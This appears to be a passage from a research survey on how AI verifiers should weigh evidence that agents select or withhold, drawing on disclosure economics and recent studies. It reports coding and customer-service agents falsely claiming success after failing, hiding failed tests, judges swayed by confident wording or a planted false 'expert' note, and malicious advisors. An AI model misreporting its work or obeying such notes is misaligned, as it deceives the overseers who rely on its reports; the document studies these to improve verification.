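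Models can also make almost no use of the option to abstain. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 label each answer choice in medical multiple-choice questions as true, false or unknown. The models labeled 0% to 3.6% of the choices "unknown". In one setting, GPT-5.5 used that label for 2.1% of the choices and was wrong on 10.3% of the rest.

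Models that judge from video how far a robot's task has advanced may guess without evidence when they have no way to abstain. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing of the task. When shown two moments from such a video, six of seven general-purpose models reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. The task had advanced out of view in 182 of the 194 steps, so most of these guesses were right, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal that the models had no basis for them. When the same models saw the whole video in order, their scores stayed nearly constant.

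### Why models take a side

Kalai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that language models guess instead of abstaining because of how they are scored. Most training and testing gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained or selected on such scores therefore learns to guess.

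This is still a hypothesis for verifiers. *Cherry-pick Override* mentions it but does not test it, because the training of commercial judges is not public. Kirichenko and colleagues report a result consistent with it. They examined Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training, and found that abstention got worse after the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. GPT-6 Astra's frequent abstentions are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, unless its training penalized wrong answers more heavily.

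Prior knowledge may also be part of why models fail to abstain. The agents that Zhang and Li tested could answer most of the questions without any data. In another test, they altered the data to support a different answer, and on questions about genes the agents followed the new evidence in only 58% of runs. This rose to 93% when Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with arbitrary codes, so that the agents could no longer rely on what they knew. A verifier that already believes a certain kind of fix usually works could likewise disregard missing test results.

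### Low confidence and insufficient evidence are different signals

A verifier can be very sure that the evidence does not settle a claim. In the coding example, three passing tests do not show that all ten pass, and the verifier needs the seven missing results because thinking more about the three will not help. A verifier can also have all ten results and still be unsure how to read them, perhaps because a log is ambiguous. It then needs help from a better reader.

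A confidence score can fail to distinguish conflicting evidence from evidence that settles a claim. When the panel in *Cherry-pick Override* took a side on a conflicting claim, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when it took a side correctly. In one case, it was 0.96 confident that face masks do not cause hypoxia. The score reflected how strongly the panel favored one side, but was a poor indicator of whether there was evidence for the other.

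*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) separates the two signals. Its system splits a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold, and a language model trained to compare texts scores how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each one. The system answers "supports" if the evidence supports every critical condition, "refutes" if it contradicts any of them, and "not enough information" otherwise. It then computes a separate confidence score and abstains if the score is too low, whatever the answer.

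The system's confidence score can hide conflicting evidence because it is the largest gap between the support and contradiction scores for any critical condition. Suppose one condition scores 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, while another scores 0.90 for both. The system answers "refutes" because it counts the second condition as contradicted, but it takes its confidence of 0.93 from the first. Neither output shows that the evidence on the second condition conflicts. A verifier should therefore report conflict as a separate finding, alongside its confidence.

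### Missing evidence can be requested, but a conflict may remain

If evidence is missing, the verifier can often get it. When a model in the study by Ranjan and colleagues labeled any option "unknown", their system looked up the terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and had the model judge all the options again. On one set of questions, this raised the share of options that GPT-5.5 judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2%. Part of the gain came from the model answering more often, because the study counts "unknown" as an error. Liang and colleagues found that five robot evaluators did better with a poor main view and two extra cameras than with one good view.

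When evidence conflicts, the verifier already has evidence for and against the claim, and more of the same kind may only add to both sides. Some conflicts disappear once the verifier knows more about the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* also used a test set that paired sentences from before and after a Wikipedia edit. Some of those pairs may conflict only because the facts changed, and a date in the claim would resolve those conflicts.

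Other conflicts arise because the claim is vague. Suppose the coding agent reports that a feature is "now reliable", and the feature works in 97 of 100 runs. More runs will not settle whether that is reliable enough. The verifier should ask the agent to restate the claim with a testable failure rate, or pass the case to a person with the evidence on both sides.

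## What to infer from evidence that the source selected

When a source chooses what to show, the verifier has to ask how likely the source was to show this evidence. That can be very different from how likely the evidence is in itself. Depending on how the coding agent's three passing tests ended up in the report, they may mean that the fix probably works, that it has an even chance of working, or that it is almost certainly broken.

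Suppose the verifier starts with even odds that the fix works. Suppose also that each test passes 90% of the time if the fix works and 50% of the time if it is broken, since a working fix can fail an outdated test and a broken one can pass tests that never touch the fault. Assume that the results are independent for a given fix. The verifier can then apply Bayes' rule by comparing how likely it would be to receive this report if the fix worked with how likely it would be if the fix were broken.

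If someone picked three tests at random, a working fix passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and a broken fix does with probability 0.125. If all three pass, the probability that the fix works is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85.

Now suppose the agent ran ten tests but the report form has room for only three. The agent will show three passes whenever it has at least three. A working fix almost always produces that many, but a broken fix does too in 94.5% of cases. The report therefore hardly helps distinguish them, and the probability that the fix works is 0.51.

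Finally, suppose the agent could have shown all ten results and would have shown every pass. If it showed only three passes, the other seven results were failures. A broken fix produces this outcome 11.7% of the time, and a working fix produces it less than once in 100,000 times.

| How the three passes were chosen | Chance of this report if the fix works | Chance if it is broken | Probability that the fix works |
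|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests picked at random | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| Best three of ten, with room for three | over 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.51 |
| Every pass out of ten, with room for ten | 0.000009 | 0.117 | 0.00007 |

Under the earlier thresholds (accept above 0.95, reject below 0.25), the verifier should abstain or request more evidence in the first two cases and reject in the last. Six passes would raise its probability estimate above 0.95 if the tests were chosen at random, but only to 0.73 if the source chose the best six of ten.

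Selection weakens evidence more when the source has more results to choose from. Three passing tests give a 0.85 probability that the fix works if the agent ran only those three, 0.75 if it picked them from four, and 0.66 if it picked them from five. The effect also depends on how easily a false claim produces good evidence. If a broken fix passed each test only 10% of the time, three passes picked from ten tests would still give a probability of 0.93. A verifier that has to rely on selected evidence should therefore prefer tests that a broken fix rarely passes.

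### Why silence can count against the source

The last row of the table treats every missing result as a failure. The argument for this comes from economics, where Grossman and Milgrom each published a version in 1981. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that skepticism toward silence forces the source to reveal everything.

Suppose a sender knows a whole number from 1 to 5 and wants a receiver to guess high. The sender can prove the number or stay silent, but can't lie. If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would guess the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving it. Silence then means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 prove it too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 also do better by proving it. Only senders with a 1 are left, so a receiver who follows the argument guesses 1 whenever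 the sender is silent. Economists call this unraveling.

The same steps apply to the coding agent, starting from a perfect record. An agent with ten passes shows all ten, so a verifier who sees only nine can infer one failure. An agent with nine passes therefore gains nothing by hiding a pass.

The argument requires that the source can't forge evidence but can show it without expense or effort, and that the receiver knows the source has the evidence and which verdict the source wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that one self-interested source can be enough to bring out the truth if the receiver is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the source's interests. If the receiver isn't, adding competing sources doesn't generally solve the problem, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

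### When silence has an innocent explanation

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the source has evidence. A source with none usually can't prove that it has none, so a source with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

Suppose a test shows for certain whether a fix works, but with probability q the agent could not run it. The agent reports a pass but stays silent about a failure, so the verifier can't tell whether a silent agent saw the test fail or could not run it. If the fix was initially as likely to work as not, the probability that it works given silence is q/(1 + q). That is zero if the agent could certainly have run the test, 0.09 if q is 10%, and 0.33 if q is 50%. If the verifier rejects any fix with less than a 0.25 probability of working, it should reject on silence only when q is below one third.

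Disclosure can also be a burden for the source. A slow test takes computing time, and a long report may exceed a length limit. Suppose the quality of a source's work is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and proving it is as bad for the source as losing 10 points. Sources below 20 then stay silent. The receiver values silence at 10, the average quality of the silent sources, and a source at exactly 20 gets the same 10 if it proves its quality, because the burden takes 10 points from its 20.

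*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats these two explanations as one. Each source has its own cost of disclosure, which the receiver can't see, and having no evidence counts as an infinite cost. A source discloses if the value of its evidence, minus the cost, is at least the value the receiver would infer from silence. That inferred value is the average among sources that stay silent, so the disclosure rule and the inference have to be solved together.

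However, a source may disclose its results even when it has to pay to do so. If silent sources might include some with disastrous results, the receiver assumes the results behind silence are so bad that even a source with poor results does better by paying to disclose them. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can therefore persist despite the cost, which contradicts a common claim in the accounting literature.

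### Hiding good results to look small

The verifier may also not know how much evidence the source has. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies senders with large datasets who can omit any observations. The receiver can more easily confirm that the data are real than that they are complete.

A small version of this problem shows why an agent might hide even passing tests. Suppose the agent does not say how many tests it ran, and the verifier thinks three and ten are equally likely. The agent ran ten, and seven passed. If it shows all seven, the verifier knows it ran ten and infers three failures, which gives a probability of 0.33. If it shows only three passes, it looks like an agent that ran three tests and passed them all. It therefore does better to hide four passes along with the three failures.

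A verifier that expects this should assign 0.44 to a report of three passes. Agents with eight or more passes out of ten still show everything, because their full record is worth at least 0.82. Agents with long, mediocre records gain. Agents that ran only three tests and passed all of them lose, because their honest report would be worth 0.85 if the verifier knew it was complete. Gao finds the same pattern more generally: senders with little data disclose all of it and are hurt by the receiver's doubts, while senders with a lot of data and a weak case benefit. The effect disappears as the receiver becomes more certain of how much data the sender has.

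In Gao's model, a sender with a weak case submits data that look like the complete record of a sender with a stronger case, and such a record can include some bad results. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, finds something related for a hedge fund that decides how far back its published trading record goes. The fund can cut off the early weeks, but it can't remove a bad week from the middle. Investors don't know when trading began, so no record is long enough to rule out earlier losses. The fund sometimes leaves poor early returns in the record, and investors who understand its incentives don't think less of the fund because of them. An agent that pastes the end of a long log can likewise choose where the excerpt starts, so a visible failure in the excerpt doesn't show that the log is complete.

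### People are too trusting of silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015; journal version 2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested the unraveling argument on 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

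According to the theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent. In the group that kept the same roles and got no feedback, senders reported a 5 in 97% of cases, a 4 in 95%, a 3 in 82%, a 2 in 42% and a 1 in 11%. When senders stayed silent, the true average was 1.73 but receivers guessed 2.24 on average, so hiding a 2 was profitable. Receivers also misjudged how often senders with a 2 reported it, estimating 27%.

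A receiver who assumed the worst and always guessed 1 would have guessed too low by an average of 0.73. What to infer from silence depends on how sources actually behave, and full unraveling, where only sources with the worst evidence stay silent, is only one possibility. A verifier that treats every omission as a failure will misjudge sources that omit things for other reasons.

Neither raising the payments tenfold nor showing people how often senders had reported each number reduced the receivers' errors. Learning the true number after every round did reduce them. In the last 15 rounds with this feedback, receivers guessed 1.50 when the sender reported nothing, and the true average was 1.46. By analogy, developers should give a verifier the outcomes of cases in which the source left something out, since a general warning about omissions may not be enough.

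### Selection does more damage than concealment

Jin's senders had one fact each, so they could hide it but couldn't choose among several. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared hiding with choosing in an experiment with 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. A red urn held 45% A balls and 10% D balls, and a yellow urn held 10% A balls and 45% D balls. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and the receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when this probability was higher, whatever the urn's color.

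Farina and colleagues ran six versions, or treatments, and analyzed the last 15 of 30 rounds. They compared each guess with the best possible guess given how senders in that treatment had really behaved:

| Balls drawn | Balls the sender could show | Share of the allowed balls shown | Guesses too high by (percentage points) | Correlation between guess and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
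| 10 | 1 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had no more balls than they could show, they often hid some. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed and picked good ones. So requiring a source to fill every slot in a report would change little when the source has a large pool of evidence.

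Receivers were too optimistic in response to both tactics. When a sender who could have shown every ball showed none, they overestimated by 9.9 points in the one-ball version and 14.6 in the three-ball version. When a sender filled every slot with balls chosen from a larger pool, they overestimated by 4.7 to 11.6 points. The errors were similar in size, but selection did more harm overall because senders used it far more often.

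Receivers made some allowance for selection. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had fifty to choose from. 82% is correct for a ball that nobody selected. But if every sender showed the best ball, an A chosen from fifty would be almost no evidence of a red urn, because a yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time.

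In each treatment, however, a minority of senders (17% in the version with three balls out of fifty) tended to hold back good balls when the urn was yellow, even though this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Partly because of them, the messages in that version held more information than the theory predicts. An ideal receiver could have reached a correlation of 0.39, compared with a predicted 0.22, but the actual receivers reached only 0.15. A developer should not assume that a coding agent is similarly averse to deception, especially if its training rewarded it for accepted fixes.

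Letting the sender show more helps if the pool is not too large. With ten balls drawn, letting the sender show up to three balls instead of one increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With fifty drawn, it made no significant difference.

Shrinking the pool has mixed effects, because a selection from a larger pool can be more informative. An ideal receiver would have learned more from the best three of ten balls (a correlation of 0.82) than from all three of three (0.73). A sender who can't find three good balls among ten reveals that the urn is probably yellow. The coding agent is in the same position if it ran ten tests, only two passed, and the form has three spaces for passes.

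### Language models as senders and receivers

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play the sender and the receiver in a game called MixTalk. The sender might be applying for a job, filing an insurance claim or selling a used car. It gets 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver has tools for checking half of them. The sender states values for any number of the facts, truthfully or not, and adds a short persuasive note. Each value it states reduces its payoff.

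The receiver can check only two to four facts in the 12-fact version and three to eight in the 24-fact version. Checks use up points, and some are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact, including the ones the sender left out. The sender gains from a high estimate on some facts and from an accurate one on others. If a fully reliable check shows that the sender made a false statement, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

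Mahmud and colleagues measured how receivers treated what they were told and what they were not told. Each measure gives more weight to facts that matter more to the receiver's score:

- Skepticism is the share of stated facts on which the receiver's final estimate differs from the sender's statement.
- Paranoia is the share of stated facts on which the receiver departed from a statement that was true.
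- Pessimism is how far the receiver's estimates of omitted facts fall below the values it would expect before hearing from the sender. Zero means that, on average, it drew no negative conclusion from omissions.

Five models played every other model and themselves, with 90 episodes for each pairing. These are the results for receivers in the 12-fact version:

| Receiver | Skepticism | Paranoia | Pessimism | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score |
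|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The models were about equally accurate, and their scores differed mostly because of how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini finished last because it spent more than twice as much as any other model. Accuracy also overstates how well the models did, because a receiver got full marks for accuracy in any episode where it caught a single lie with a fully reliable check.

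High skepticism did not guarantee good judgment. About two fifths of what GPT-5-mini disbelieved, by weight, was true, compared with about a quarter for Gemini 3 Flash, which was also slightly more accurate.

Pessimism was low throughout. In the 24-fact version it was within 0.02 of zero for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, although senders left out at least half of the facts by weight. These low scores are weak evidence that the models fail to draw conclusions from silence, as Jin's receivers often did. The prompt told receivers to fall back on their starting expectation for an omitted fact if they had no relevant information, which may have discouraged them from counting the omission as information. Senders also had an innocent reason to leave facts out, since every statement carried a penalty.

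According to Mahmud and colleagues, models that are good senders are mostly poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi was among the best senders and a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. But the pattern is loose, since GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both. All five models tested date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

A further experiment varied how much the receiver could verify, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could verify nothing and statements were free, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender disclosed, Grok largely stopped inventing and instead left out unfavorable facts. GPT-5-mini was most accurate when it could verify everything disclosed, less accurate in the ordinary game and least accurate when it could verify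 nothing.

Better checking of what a source states can lead the source to omit facts instead of lying. The receiver should then become more suspicious of omissions, because a source with favorable facts could have proved them. GPT-5-mini was instead more pessimistic about omitted facts when verification was weaker, and also more paranoid about stated ones. This suggests a general wariness that increases as the channel becomes less reliable, though a single pair of models can't establish that.

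Mahmud and colleagues calculated how often the best receiver in each episode had checked each kind of fact. They gave one receiver, Grok, those rates in a short instruction that also capped its spending. Grok's score rose by 3.6% across both versions, mainly because it paid for fewer checks.

### Judge the report by how it was produced

The verifier should estimate, for each possible truth, how likely this source would have been to send exactly this report. To do that, it must estimate how much evidence the source had, how much of it the source was free to show, and how similar sources behave. If the verifier takes the evidence at face value, it will make the errors that Farina's receivers made, and if it treats all missing evidence as a sign of failure, it will reject good work from sources that had nothing more to show.

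The verifier often does not know how much evidence exists. Farina and colleagues told their receivers how many balls the sender had, but note that in practice a receiver may not know this. Suppose the report form has three spaces, and the verifier thinks it equally likely that the agent ran three tests or ten. If the agent reports three passes, the verifier should assign a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.85 if it knew the agent had run three tests and 0.51 if it knew the agent had run ten.

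The verifier can still sometimes decide without knowing the size of the pool. Three passes don't justify accepting the fix under any of these assumptions, because even the highest probability, 0.85, is below the 0.95 threshold. Before rejecting the fix, however, the verifier needs to know whether the other seven results exist and whether the agent could have shown them, because the answer can move the probability from 0.51 to almost zero. Asking for the seven results helps even if the agent doesn't supply them, because a refusal without a good reason removes most of the innocent explanations.

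The verifier should get the number of tests run from a record the agent can't edit, such as the test system's own log, because an agent that hides failures can also understate how many tests it ran. If the verifier picks the tests at random, it doesn't need this number to interpret the results. Otherwise, the log has to include every run, including repeats of the same test. A test that passes half the time will pass at least once in five runs 97% of the time, and the agent can show only that run.

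## How much weight to give the source's own word

"The fix works" and "ten tests ran" are statements by the coding agent, which could have written them whether or not they were true. The test system's own log and any test the verifier runs itself are observations, because their results depend on the code and not on what the agent says. Test output pasted into the agent's report is also a statement, since the agent could have typed it. A verifier should give statements some weight but seldom accept work on statements alone, much as auditors do not rely only on written statements by management.

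In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a noisy image, then revised their answers after seeing another player's number. Even these older models moved further toward the number when they had "spied" it than when the other player had offered it as advice.

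### When a statement carries information

The weight of a statement depends on how much more often the source makes it when it is true than when it is false. If the agent claims success for every working fix and for 10% of broken ones, "it works" multiplies the odds by ten, which raises an even chance to 0.91. If the agent claims success every time, the claim doesn't change the odds. For the claim to raise an even chance to the 0.95 threshold, the agent can make it for no more than one in 19 broken fixes, even if it makes it for every working one.

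A track record can show how often the agent makes false claims if someone independently checked the outcomes. The agent would have to report 56 out of 56 broken fixes honestly to show with 95% confidence that it makes false claims about fewer than one in 19. That record may no longer apply once developers retrain the agent or give it a different kind of work.

Penalizing false claims also makes the agent's statements more credible. Suppose the agent gains 1 if the verifier accepts a broken fix, loses 4 if the verifier catches the false claim, and gets 0 if it admits failure. Lying then has a lower expected reward than admitting failure if the verifier checks more than a fifth of reports. If a caught lie also gets 0, lying has the higher expected reward whenever there is any chance it will go undetected. Training creates this incentive when it gives no reward for rejected fixes and no extra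 penalty for false claims.

The source's interests matter too. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) suggests that inferred motives explain why juries believe eyewitnesses more than defendants, and why shoppers trust other customers' reviews more than advertisements. Wu and colleagues use a formula from this research. If the listener takes action a, the speaker's reward is

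λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

where R_L is the listener's benefit and R_S is the speaker's own. λ is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker favors whichever statement would bring it more reward from a listener who believed everything. A vigilant listener knows this and works backward from the statement to what is probably true.

Suppose a trusting team merges any fix that the agent calls working. A merge is worth 1 to the agent. It is worth 1 to the team if the fix works and −5 if it is broken. Not merging is worth 0 to both. The formula has a setting for how reliably the speaker picks the more rewarding statement. With that at 1 and even starting odds, it gives:

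| Agent's concern for the team (λ) | Says "it works" when it does | Says "it works" when it is broken | Probability that it works, given the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In practice the verifier does not know λ and has to average over the plausible values.

Statements against the source's own interest usually deserve more trust, because an agent that gains from acceptance has no selfish reason to call a working fix broken. With λ at 0.5, an admission of failure lowers the probability that the fix works to 0.23, which is below the 0.25 threshold for rejecting. But an agent may admit failure because it gains from ending a hard task early, or admit a small flaw to make its other claims more believable.

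### Agents that claim success after failing

Advani measured how often agents falsely claim success, using 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. A program scores each run by comparing the final database with the state it should be in, so the agent's claims don't affect the result. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In one of them, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database.

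Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 (36%), the agent claimed success. In 753 (44%), it admitted failure, handed the customer over or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 were ambiguous. He checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. The share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking that it had.

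It also varied by setting:

| Type of customer service | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, while in telecom the simulated customer could check the state independently. An agent may be less likely to claim that a problem is solved when the customer can see that it isn't. But the telecom figure comes from one domain and only 15 false successes, and the tasks differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

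If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, these rates imply that the claim raises the probability of success from 78% to 89% in the airline tasks and from 89% to 99.6% in telecom. The airline result is still too low for a verifier with a threshold of 95%. Both results are optimistic, because some of the ambiguous messages may also have contained false claims.

Language-model judges were bad at telling false successes from real ones. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each and measured how often a judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's last message, and 0.58 when it could. Giving it the full task specification did not raise its best score.

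The judges put too much weight on confident language. When they compared two failed runs, one with a false claim and the other with an honest admission, they found the honest one more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. A developer who used such judges to supply rewards would therefore teach agents to make false claims. Removing the confident closings helped the best judge only a little and made another slightly worse, so the closings can't be the whole explanation. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

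Judges can fail in the same way without any closing message. In AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use email, shopping and payment apps, an agent can end a task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani counted 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, excluding two agent designs that always recorded success. The agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 of these runs (76%). The judges saw only the list of actions and were close to guessing, with a best score of 0.54. They tended to treat long, complex action sequences as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data and changed nothing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can also sway judges when its actions stay the same.

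A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, and half of its flags were correct. That makes it useful for choosing which runs to check, but it still relies on the agent's text. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases, so an adaptive source could probably learn to evade the classifier.

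### Reading the state directly

A verifier can avoid much of this problem by checking what the agent changed. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built programs that read the state of 33 desktop applications, for example by opening a saved file or querying a browser's database. They compared these programs with a language-model judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also graded. The programs agreed with the human grades on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95.

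The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide which screenshots to inspect, and could ask for more. But screenshots hide small errors. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring ones, which looks almost right on screen, though the mistake is obvious in the file. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view.

The comparison favors programs somewhat, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that programs could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes. The programs also needed debugging, and before it they agreed with people about 85% of the time. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and looked for disagreements between the programs and a language-model evaluator. They found disagreements on 159 tasks, traced 76 to errors in the programs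 and repaired 68 of those. So a judge that is less accurate than a program can still help find the program's mistakes.

A verifier that checks a claim directly also has to look in the right place. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten fixes that an agent had announced on a platform they help run. Four failed the check at the stated location. For two of these, the code was in a different file, and for a third it was in a different directory. Lei and Lei could not explain the fourth failure, because the code was in the stated file after all. In the first two cases, the agent may have put the code in the wrong file or just named the wrong one. A verifier that can't find a fix at the stated location should therefore search more widely before rejecting it. Finding the code doesn't show that it works, and Lei and Lei did not run it.

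### A stated verdict can override the judge's own evidence

A judge that can inspect everything may still defer to what someone tells it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files. The judges decided whether agents had completed tasks from five sets, from file handling to software repair. Each judge first graded every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the run three more times with a note falsely claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

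| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

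Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate when notes contradicted only its correct verdicts. The worst single result was for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, where it reversed 36 of 47 correct verdicts because of the note.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the agent because the expert had said so. Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, classify the errors by majority vote. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' errors, the judge similarly found the right answer and then overrode it. The smaller judges were more likely to stop investigating early or to invent a reason for the new verdict. For the Claude judges, longer investigations were associated with more overturned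 verdicts, so telling them to look harder is unlikely to help.

Some deference is reasonable. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time, an expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right 74% of the time. But the judge had no evidence that the expert existed. And once the judge has counted the records, its average accuracy is the wrong figure to compare with the expert's, because the count is far more reliable than its typical verdict.

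The wording of the note made a large difference. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a fixed list a failed run contained, and a note then named the errors. The judge then marked 80% of the errors it had previously left unmarked when the note attributed them to a domain expert, compared with 38% when the note attributed them to an earlier language-model judge. Asking the judge to verify the errors had a much smaller effect than asserting that they were present. Even a casual remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought it might be incomplete overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average. A developer who passes on an earlier reviewer's concerns should therefore phrase them as questions to check and leave out the verdict.

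Warnings help, but they also suppress useful corrections. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that prior reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The warning cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, and the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Suppose a judge gets 750 of 1,000 cases right and receives a contrary note on every one. Without the warning, the notes would overturn 135 correct verdicts and correct 75 wrong ones. With it, they would overturn about 38 and correct 30. The warning is worthwhile in this example, but it could do harm if the notes came from a reviewer who was usually right. Making the judge cite a specific observation for every requirement only reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 16%.

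About a third of the corrections happened because the note prompted the judge to make a check it had skipped. A verifier could try to keep that benefit by reaching its own verdict before reading any others. If another verdict disagreed with its own, it would check again and change its verdict only if it found new evidence.

### What blanket distrust costs

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured both the harm from bad advice and the loss from ignoring good advice. Six models each attempted 24 tasks of three kinds: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best online offer without falling for a scam, and picking the one code change out of four that repairs a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave either honest or malicious advice. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Malicious advice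 lowered this by 40.6 percentage points on average, and honest advice raised it by 19.9.

The models could often recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average rating of −0.47 to actions recommended by malicious advisors and 0.54 to those recommended by honest advisors. Robinson and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that keeps the advisor's arguments away from the decision. In three separate requests, the model extracts the recommended action from the advice, rates that action without seeing the advice, and independently chooses an action.

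The procedure then updates its trust in the advisor, which starts at 0.5. A good rating raises trust and a bad one lowers it, with extreme ratings counting for more. After the first rating v, trust is 0.5 + 0.25v|v|, so a rating of −0.6 lowers it to 0.41 and a perfect rating of 1 raises it to only 0.75. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when its trust in the advisor exceeds an estimate of its own success rate.

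With malicious advice, this procedure raised success by 36.4 points and recovered most of the loss. A reminder that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 points, but by less than one point on the code tasks. With honest advice, the procedure lowered success by 17.2 points and the reminder lowered it by 15.6, which removed most of the benefit of an honest advisor.

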